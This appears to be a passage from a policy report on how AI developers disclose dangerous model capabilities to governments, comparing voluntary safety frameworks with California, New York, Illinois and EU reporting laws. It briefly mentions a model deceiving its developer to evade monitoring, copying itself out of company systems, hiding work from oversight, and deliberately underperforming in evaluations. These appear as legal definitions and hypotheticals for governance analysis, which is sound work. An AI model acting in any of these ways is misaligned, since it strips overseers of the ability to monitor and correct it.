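A clearinghouse may be most useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on only 14 of them. That is 1.3 percent, about the usual rate for software flaws. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 26 of the 2,000 flaws in the invented report. Nobody can tell the hospital for certain which 26, but a clearinghouse can prioritize flaws in internet-facing software that already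 have working attacks.

Confirmed attacks undercount the true number, since some go unnoticed. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and attackers exploited about 23 percent of these flaws on or before the day of publication. Yet organisations sometimes take months to install even critical fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that manages vulnerability disclosure, told the magazine that organisations could never patch everything promptly, even before these models.

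The maintainers are another bottleneck. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, had produced more than 23,000 findings but, by VulnCheck's count, only 126 published entries. Some findings are deliberately kept secret during repairs, so the gap doesn't measure how many flaws remain open. But the load is rising. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record.

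### What software disclosure teaches

Coordinated Disclosure is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the way security researchers report flaws in other people's software. The researcher tells the software's maker privately, often through a neutral coordinator, and the public hears about the flaw once a fix is ready.

Current practice for reporting security flaws in software emerged from years of conflict between researchers and companies. According to a paper for Aspen Digital by four Comcast employees, researchers in the early years sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed. Both harmed users. Companies also often treated the researchers as criminals. A coordination centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, others followed, and their practices gradually became international standards. Researchers who acted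 in good faith gained legal protection, and many now earn rewards for the flaws they find.

AI reporting can copy much of this: a known address for reports, private warnings to those who can help, a common format, and protection for honest reporters. It can also use some of the same systems. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, whose team coordinates disclosures for the main international catalogue of software flaws, said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in that programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* explains that they could join the 502 organisations authorised to publish entries in the catalogue.

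But a developer can't remove a capability the way a maintainer can fix a flaw in a web server for everyone who installs the update. The developer of a model that finds flaws can restrict access, train the model to refuse, or withhold it entirely, but the ability remains in the weights. The model will also find new flaws in software that people have just repaired. In cybersecurity, defenders can at least use the model to list flaws to fix. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments used frontier models in a series of hackathons to find and patch more than 400 flaws. Biology has no such list, so if a model can design dangerous pathogens, defenders have to develop better screening of DNA orders, or vaccines, and both take far longer than a software update.

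Withholding the model also helps only until somebody else trains a similar one. The designers conceded that advance warning works when hostile actors either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. For software flaws, the second condition is quickly ceasing to hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes tests of 50 models by the security firm Forescout. In 2025, 55 percent of models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent failed at writing attacks. In 2026, all of them managed the research and half could produce a working attack by themselves. One of the two best was Kimi K2.5, whose weights anybody can download. Forescout acknowledged that these models might not match Mythos in scale, speed or quality.

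By November, people with no training could use AI to find software vulnerabilities. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. Flaws are much easier to find in a plugin than in an operating system, but a clearinghouse that receives a report about a new model should still assume that it has months to act, and probably not years.

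The person who finds a software flaw is usually an outsider who has no reason to protect the maker and can go public if the maker does nothing. A capability report normally comes from the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. If that company keeps quiet, there is usually no outsider ready to publish the finding. Software disclosure norms are therefore not enough for AI, and the rules also have to put pressure on companies to report, through legal duties, outside testers or protections for employees who speak up.

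The Comcast staff would extend the analogy from reports to the models themselves. They want public rules on who may use a powerful cyber model before its general release, what those users must do in return, in what order they get access, who convenes them and who writes the rules. They argue that a developer that picks its own partners will overlook whole industries whose software it doesn't know. Comcast runs a large communications network and would be a natural candidate for access, so its staff aren't neutral. But their point about coverage is sound, because a water company, for example, can't search its own control software with a model that only banks and technology firms may use.

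### One office or several

A single office makes reporting easier. A researcher who discovers a dangerous ability knows where to report it, and a company has one relationship to maintain and one form to fill in. A single office can also notice when three companies report the same ability within a month, which separate offices might miss.

Kolt and colleagues instead suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients for reports in their own fields, and that a company might share its most dangerous findings with only some of the participating agencies. Specialists understand the reports sooner, and a breach at one agency doesn't expose everything.

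The two designs differ less than they seem to, because Coordinated Disclosure centralises only how reports are received and sorted, and leaves the response to specialists. A company could still call a contact at the health department directly. This arrangement seems better than separate offices with nothing above them, because a model that crosses a cyber threshold may well cross a biological one in the same month, and someone should see both reports.

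By the autumn of 2026, the United States had built something closer to separate offices. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, so a company that has a dangerous model but hasn't yet run it on anyone's code has little to send there. The June order created a different process for the models, though like Gold Eagle it wasn't designed for biology. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models", as the law firm A&O Shearman explains.

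Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants to fill that gap with an "AI Threat Fusion Center". She chose to start with biology because she expects the next alarm there. In 2025, models beat 94 percent of expert virologists on one benchmark, although *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026) notes that it tested knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

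Under her plan, companies and intelligence agencies would share information with each other. A company may see a user asking odd questions about a virus but not know whether they match anything a real weapons programme is attempting. Intelligence agencies, which can't see the questions, may know what such programmes are struggling with. The center would keep both kinds of information in one secure building, with staff cleared to read it. It would also run classified tests of models and send companies warnings as "tear lines", versions of a secret report with the most sensitive parts removed.

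Hersman expects security clearances to be slow and limited to American citizens, which rules out many of the people who build these models. Some of the legal relief she wants on export controls may need an act of Congress. She would rather have a stopgap soon than an ideal center too late, and she advises the government to fill gaps instead of centralizing everything. A center of this kind could serve as the biology working group in the 2024 design, but the government would still lack the single office that would send the center reports and compare them with those from other fields.

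### Leaks, trade secrets and misuse

A report on a dangerous model can expose a company's research to competitors and show hostile states what to look for. Both 2024 designs therefore limit what each reader gets. Under Coordinated Disclosure, the company never shares the recipe for the model, and officials would use an existing trade-secret exemption to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption stops journalists and rivals from obtaining the information by request, but keeping it from spies depends on the agency's security. For that reason, Kolt and colleagues put the ability to guard sensitive information first among the qualities a government recipient needs.

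Each restriction on who can read a report also excludes someone who could have helped. In the invented case, the maintainer can't fix a flaw that the working group is keeping secret. Sending information in stages, with each recipient getting only its own part, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Some companies may keep quiet because they are afraid of breaking the law. A model might work out something close to a nuclear secret, and mishandling such secrets is a crime even if they come from a chatbot. Hersman warns that a company that passes on findings about weapons may break export controls, which makes silence the safer choice. Sharing information with competitors also raises antitrust concerns. In 2014 the US competition authorities told companies that sharing cyber threat information would not normally cause antitrust problems, and a similar statement about dangerous capabilities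 would be easy to issue.

The hardest safeguards to design are those against the government that receives the report. Officials might use what a company discloses to punish it. Hersman proposes a firewall to keep information shared with the center from being used for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and a board with members from both companies and government. But officials need to be able to act on what they learn, so the firewall can't be too strict. A reasonable rule would forbid penalties based on an honest report but allow protective measures, such as ordering a company to guard the weights better or delay a release.

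Companies may not trust that line. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, which rules out compulsory licensing, the government forced Anthropic to take down two models over what the company called a narrow weakness in their safeguards. The models did not return until 30 June. Hersman, who thinks the government's conduct looked punitive and arbitrary, says trust between the two sides is now low. Secrecy makes the distrust worse, because the test that decides which models the order covers is classified. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this lets officials widen or narrow their review without telling the public.

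A government may also want to use the capability itself. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a list of 2,000 unknown flaws would help with both. The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Hersman would keep her center separate from any foreign intelligence collection. The Treasury, by contrast, had to consult the NSA when it formed the clearinghouse for software flaws. A sharing agreement of the kind proposed in 2024 could require the agency that receives a report to disclose every flaw to the software's maintainer by a fixed date. A developer would be wise to ask for that clause before handing over the list.

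## What developers have promised to tell governments

Since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that had required reports, the federal government has depended largely on what developers volunteer. Developers have made promises in their own safety frameworks and in joint statements. A company that says it "will" notify an agency has made a firmer commitment than one that "expects" to, but if the promise has no deadline, the company can keep it and still notify the agency too late for the warning to help.

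### Anthropic's missing clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025. Under the heading "U.S. Government notice", the company promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the default safeguards on its models at the time.

This promise applied even if Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy required Anthropic to show that a new model was well below its thresholds for weapons and AI research. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed one and move to the stronger protections. Ideally, it would finish testing and decide within about a month of a model qualifying as "notably more capable".

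But the clause set no deadline, named no office and didn't specify what the notice should contain, so a one-line email to any agency with some connection to AI would probably have satisfied it.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, for models it kept from the public, it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity". This was only an expectation, but it covered internal deployment, when officials know least.

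Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) makes neither promise. The nearest provision applies when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would then identify the most worrying ways of making such weapons, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and "share this content with policymakers". This advice would be useful, but Anthropic could give it without telling anyone which of its models had prompted it.

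The policy's change log lists no such removal for versions 3.1 to 3.4, so Anthropic probably removed the government notice in the complete rewrite of 24 February 2026. The removal seems to have drawn little attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, discusses six changes in that rewrite, including the loss of the commitment to pause, but doesn't mention the government notice. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day the rewrite took effect.

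The old clause would not have covered everything that alarmed officials about Mythos Preview. Williams and Freund point out that cyber operations were never a formal category in the old policy, only a capability "under active assessment". The new policy doesn't mention them. Neither version would have required a notice solely because a model was skilled at breaking into computers.

Version 3 relies on publication instead. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Officials can read these documents like anyone else, and a 30-day deadline is firmer than the old footnote. But the deadline applies only to those two dangers. If Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model that could design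 a new pathogen, the company would not have to publish anything within 30 days because of that ability alone.

Anthropic can redact the public version of its report for legal, commercial or safety reasons, so it may leave out what an official most needs. The full report goes to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that the company consults) and at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers sometimes get a nearly complete copy. Anthropic's policy doesn't promise a copy to any government office.

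Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if one company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but it doesn't explain dropping the notice. Telling an official about a model takes very little time and doesn't reduce a company's lead unless the official responds by restricting the model.

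### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI undertakes to report incidents to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" when the law requires it, which restates duties it already has. Staff also consider whether other "external outreach is advisable", so the company can tell officials more than the law requires but does not have to.

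The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. However, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A company that already makes its internal decisions this way could notify officials at the same time with little extra work.

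In June 2026 OpenAI made a separate promise about releases, agreeing to comply with President Trump's voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Because the order provides for 30 days of government access, the promise has a clear recipient and a rough timetable, but it covers only models that OpenAI plans to release.

On 16 September OpenAI added a framework for disclosing misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Researchers report cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, and the company may tell the public before the investigation is finished. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is still "actively working on proposed reporting mechanisms" for the US government. The promised mechanisms would cover misalignment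 incidents but not model capabilities.

| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model needs more than the default protections | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | A firm promise, since dropped |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, footnote | Anthropic does not deploy a model publicly | The same | None | An expectation, since dropped |
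| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model can replace experts on new chemical or biological weapons | "Policymakers" | None | A company plan |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | An incident is reportable by law | "Appropriate authorities" | Set by the law | Restates a legal duty |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI plans a release | US government | Access for 30 days before release, under the order | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A safety, security or misalignment incident | US government | None yet | An intention to propose a channel |

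The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 percent more computing, so the rewrite may well make the rules stricter. But if a promise to notify governments depended on the word "Critical", its meaning would change whenever OpenAI redefined the word.

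### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published frameworks too. METR's survey of twelve frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has no separate entry for notifying a government, and its summary table did not show that Anthropic's version 2.2, one of the twelve, promised to do this. Anyone who wants to know whether a company has made such a promise has to read the framework itself and each new version.

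The thresholds in these four frameworks could all be used to trigger a notice to governments, but the companies differ in how firmly they have committed to them. Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the danger. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to rate each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. xAI's framework sets out numerical thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A notice provision with the same wording would allow xAI to notify governments without requiring it to.

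### From Seoul to the White House

The broadest joint promise dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The companies mainly promised to publish safety frameworks like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Where they could not make more detailed information public, they agreed to share it with trusted parties, such as their home governments, as appropriate.

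That last phrase lets the company decide what to share and when. The Seoul promise also concerns how a company carries out its commitments in general, so it doesn't require the company to notify governments when a particular model crosses a threshold. Some signatories haven't kept even the simpler promise to publish a framework. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

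On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The news outlet NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord is a single page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company agreed to four layers of control:

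- internal controls to monitor models in training and in use, for example for cyber and biological dangers, and to stop models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix them;
- an independent outside auditor to assess them as well;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor and receive their reports.

Under this arrangement, information goes no further than the board. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring has missed a model's ability to attack banking networks. If the auditor tells the board committee and the committee orders repairs, the company has done what the four layers require, even if no government official ever hears about the model. The president called the approach "self-policing", which seems fair.

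Dates for these commitments came later. iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, reported in December that the companies had promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The White House added that the companies wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance with the Accord. These deadlines are all for setting up an organisation, and none specifies how soon a company must report a dangerous finding, even to its own board.

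The government's own review of AI is due a day after that date, on 1 February. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Its members will be able to ask the companies what their new teams have found, but they won't have received those findings through the Accord.

Crowell & Moring note two more features that could affect how long the Accord lasts. The Accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Its signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A private notice from one company to one agency would raise far less antitrust concern than a meeting of six competitors.

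### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of its strongest models. He proposed, among other things, letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI then announced that his company also intended to place third-party evaluators in its development teams to watch for safety problems.

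Placing evaluators with the development team could close much of the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know. An evaluator who receives a finished model has only the last few weeks before release to study it. An evaluator working alongside the developers could see a surprising result the same day they do, and could ask why a test was cancelled.

Whether an official would hear about that result depends on the evaluator's contract. Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports give some idea of what to expect. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with the company and criticism of its conduct, but they may not disclose confidential information, including national security matters and details such as a model's architecture or size. Under similar terms, an embedded evaluator could warn the public in general words but would need the company's permission to give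 an official the evidence.

One sentence in the contract could change this by allowing the evaluator to report any finding about a dangerous capability to a named government office. CAISI would be an obvious choice in the United States. The company would lose some control over the timing and might worry that evaluators would report every ambiguous result. That worry seems manageable, since the office could discuss the result with the company before doing anything else.

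Reviewers' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic wants its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and it wants to avoid teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on continued work with AI developers. An evaluator who works with a development team every day, and whose employer wants the contract renewed, may find it awkward to report that team to the government, and so may not use a right to report.

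### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Voluntary promises can work quickly. OpenAI published its doubt about Astra the day after forming it. It had also told Axios in early August that it was pausing some work because of the model's cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The quarterly survey that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 could have taken months to produce the same information.

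Companies can also correct a badly worded promise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Two of them revised its definition of the point at which AI dramatically accelerates research, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Legislators would struggle to amend a statute that often, so officials could receive the wrong notices for years if the law defined a threshold poorly.

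A company may be more willing to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers less demanding requirements. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or to pause. Williams and Freund relay the company's view that this gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold is weak evidence that looser requirements encourage candour, because it came in a share prospectus, where the law punishes companies that mislead investors.

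The main objection is that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes. Anthropic seems to have dropped its promise to notify the government in this way, and other promises have turned out to be weaker than they looked. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, in a footnote, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without similar ones. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that Anthropic had presented the policy as unconditional and called the move to a conditional one "massive". Williams and Freund reply, in effect, that it was always conditional. Both can be right, since most readers would have missed the footnote, but an official who had planned around the main text would have been mistaken.

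Williams and Freund nonetheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than leave a commitment in place that it won't follow. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

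OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that law can make commitments last longer. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Thirteen months later, "harmful manipulation" was one of four risk categories in the framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations. This is far from a strict rule, since the company describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing beforehand. But a regulator can at least ask about a category that a company would otherwise have dropped.

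Both companies seem to accept that promises are not enough. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can test models before release. Until Congress acts, the government could ask each developer to sign an agreement with a named office that sets a deadline in days and requires 90 days' warning before withdrawing. A company could still withdraw, but officials would know before the next dangerous model arrived.

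## Reporting duties already in law

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws that require frontier developers to report to officials. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027 and share most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

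The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Thirteen independent experts then wrote a Code of Practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. According to AI Futures, a blog by forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress, all the leading American developers except Meta have said they intend to follow the Code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
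| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and, for incidents, the Attorney General | European AI Office and, for incidents, national authorities |
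| Reports due without any harm | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | The same, on a schedule agreed with the agency | Notice of a model above the compute threshold; capability forecasts; a report on each new model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
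| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Publication only where it helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of revenue |

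### Who has to report

The state laws count all the computation that goes into a model, including fine-tuning after the main training run. Every developer above the computation threshold must report incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send officials summaries of the risks from internal use.

In its first weeks, SB 53 may have required these summaries from just one company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. If other companies had trained models above the threshold without publishing their compute figures, the law would have covered them without outsiders knowing.

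New York will require each large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and three people who will answer government inquiries, so officials would at least know whom to call in an emergency. A developer that fails to file must pay $1,000 a day. The state will publish the list of companies but keep the contact details private.

### Incidents

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It covers four situations:

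- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

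The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

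The first three of the four situations require harm. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could design pathogens, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident in any of the three states until somebody was hurt. The European rules are stricter on this point. AI Futures explains that a company must tell the AI Office and the relevant national governments within days if hackers steal a model or a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

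Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A shorter deadline for a theft than for a death makes sense, because the authorities will usually hear of a death anyway, while the company may be the only one that knows its model has been stolen.

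The deception clause in the state laws comes closest to requiring a warning before harm. It applies to something a model has done, so a test result showing that a model *could* deceive its developer would not be enough to require a report.

New York's deadline is also harder to delay than one that depends on a formal finding. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the company can't postpone the report by continuing to deliberate. The same wording could be useful in a rule for capability thresholds.

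The California Legislature seems to have wanted more than incident reports. It stated in its findings that incident reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but a capability found in a test isn't an incident.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they "deploy" a new model, which means making it available to third parties, so internal deployment doesn't count. For models that stay inside the company, the law relies on a requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use".

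This is probably the most useful provision in the state laws for early warning, because it covers models the public has never heard of and applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Officials must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which gives companies less reason to leave out sensitive details.

However, the summaries are due at regular intervals, so a developer that discovers an alarming ability the day after filing one can wait three months to report it, or longer if it has chosen another "reasonable schedule". In California the developer only has to inform Cal OES of that schedule in writing, whereas in New York the schedule needs the office's agreement. The law also doesn't specify how long or detailed a summary must be. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an accurate summary can still be too brief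 to be very useful.

The published safety frameworks could do more than the summaries. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell anyone when a model reaches a threshold in its framework, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. So if a developer promised in its framework to notify CAISI within three days of a model crossing a threshold, California could enforce that promise.

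The company could later remove the promise, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The promise would therefore be harder to drop quietly than Anthropic's old promise to notify the US government.

### What the EU receives

Of the four regimes, only the AI Act has a reporting duty that formally depends on what a model can do. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's criterion of "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. A model meets this criterion if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. In practice, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it.

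Developers plan their computing in advance, so they can notify the European Commission before training ends. But the notice, like the declarations the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, contains little information about what the model can do. The Commission has indicated that it will raise the computing threshold as the technology advances, which would reduce the number of notices but not make them more informative.

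The Code's report on each new model contains much more. According to AI Futures, the developer must test the model rigorously, have qualified outsiders evaluate it, and send the results to the AI Office within three weeks of deployment. The tests must cover both what the model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it deliberately underperforms in evaluations. Officials also learn how well the company protects the model against theft. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to see similar information, but customers may already be using the model when the report arrives.

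Developers also have to forecast when their models will reach the next risk level in their own frameworks, and share the forecasts with the AI Office, including numbers and reasons. None of the state laws requires such forecasts. They can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's difficulties with prediction showed, but a forecast of "between March and June" would still let an office recruit specialists and arrange secure facilities before it needed them.

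### A model that automates AI research

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 a large developer in San Francisco finds that its newest model can do most of its AI researchers' work. The company uses the model only internally, it doesn't plan to sell it, and nothing has gone wrong.

If the developer sends California its summaries on the last day of each quarter, the next one is due on 31 March, 75 days after the finding. If the company had chosen to report every six months, Cal OES might not receive the summary until 30 June, 166 days after.

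Even then, the summary might not mention the finding, because automating AI research is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. A careful company would ask whether a large workforce of automated researchers could evade its control, which the definition does cover, and would probably describe the model's abilities in its summary, but a less careful company could decide that the finding was unrelated to catastrophic risk. Strong hacking skills would be harder to leave out, because the definition explicitly covers cyberattacks.

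New York would expect a summary at about the same time, since its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the researchers and the computers are all in California, the company could argue that the act doesn't cover this model. That argument would be much weaker if a few employees used the model from a Manhattan office.

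A developer would also have to send Illinois a summary, apparently by the end of March. The Illinois law delays its requirements for safety frameworks and audits until 2028, but does not delay the summaries. In 2027, a developer would therefore have to summarise any assessment it had made, but Illinois would not yet require it to have a process for making assessments. California already requires such a process, so the gap matters less for companies covered by both laws.

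The EU might not be told about the finding. AI Futures notes that a company that stops releasing frontier models in Europe also stops sending reports on them. AI Futures expects this to happen as models become expensive to serve and more valuable for internal research, which is close to the situation here. If the company had other models on the European market, an earlier forecast might have prepared the AI Office for something like this. A notice about training compute might also have revealed that a large model existed.

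So the first report any of these laws would require is due about eleven weeks after the finding. It would go to state offices and might not mention what the company found.

An employee could act much sooner: one of the testers could write to a federal agency on 16 January. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, under the same narrow definition. A tester who reported only that the model could do most of the company's research might not be protected. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

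Now suppose that in February the model starts hiding some of its work from the company's monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of losing control. That would be a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report to California within 15 days and to the other two states within 72 hours, provided that their laws covered the model. The deception would make the case more dangerous, but the model would have the same underlying ability as before, which officials could have spent weeks preparing for.

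New York could close much of this gap without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets its office make rules to implement the law and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could require developers to give notice within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a model can automate most AI research. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, since the Act's examples are requirements such as providing follow-up information on incidents and submitting frameworks. But the Act does not limit the office to those examples.

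California has a slower route. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers that the law covers. These recommendations don't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The department could still raise the problem, but lawmakers would have to amend the law.

### Filings and enforcement

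Developers can submit incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use through the state's secure reporting portal, hosted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. The page doesn't show the number received. The filings are exempt from public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request them.

The first official figures should come from an annual report that Cal OES must begin producing on 1 January 2027. The law requires this report to cover the incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form. It doesn't require figures on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many arrived or whether any led to action.

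This secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the law works. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for research automation. If SB 53 covers the company, Cal OES may have known earlier or may have learned from the prospectus, and the public record doesn't show which. Cal OES could fix this without revealing any company's secrets by publishing how many summaries it receives and how many it follows up.

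No filings are due in New York or Illinois until their laws take effect. In the EU, enforcement of the Code began only in August 2026.

Enforcement in California should be easier to see than the filings, because the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect a penalty. But the penalties are small. For a company at the threshold of $500 million in revenue, California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU could fine the same company $15 million. Neither sum would matter much to a developer that expected a few months of secrecy to put it far ahead of its competitors. AI Futures expects European fines to deter companies less as they get closer to building human-level AI and care less about current sales.

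### Can a state office act on a national security warning?

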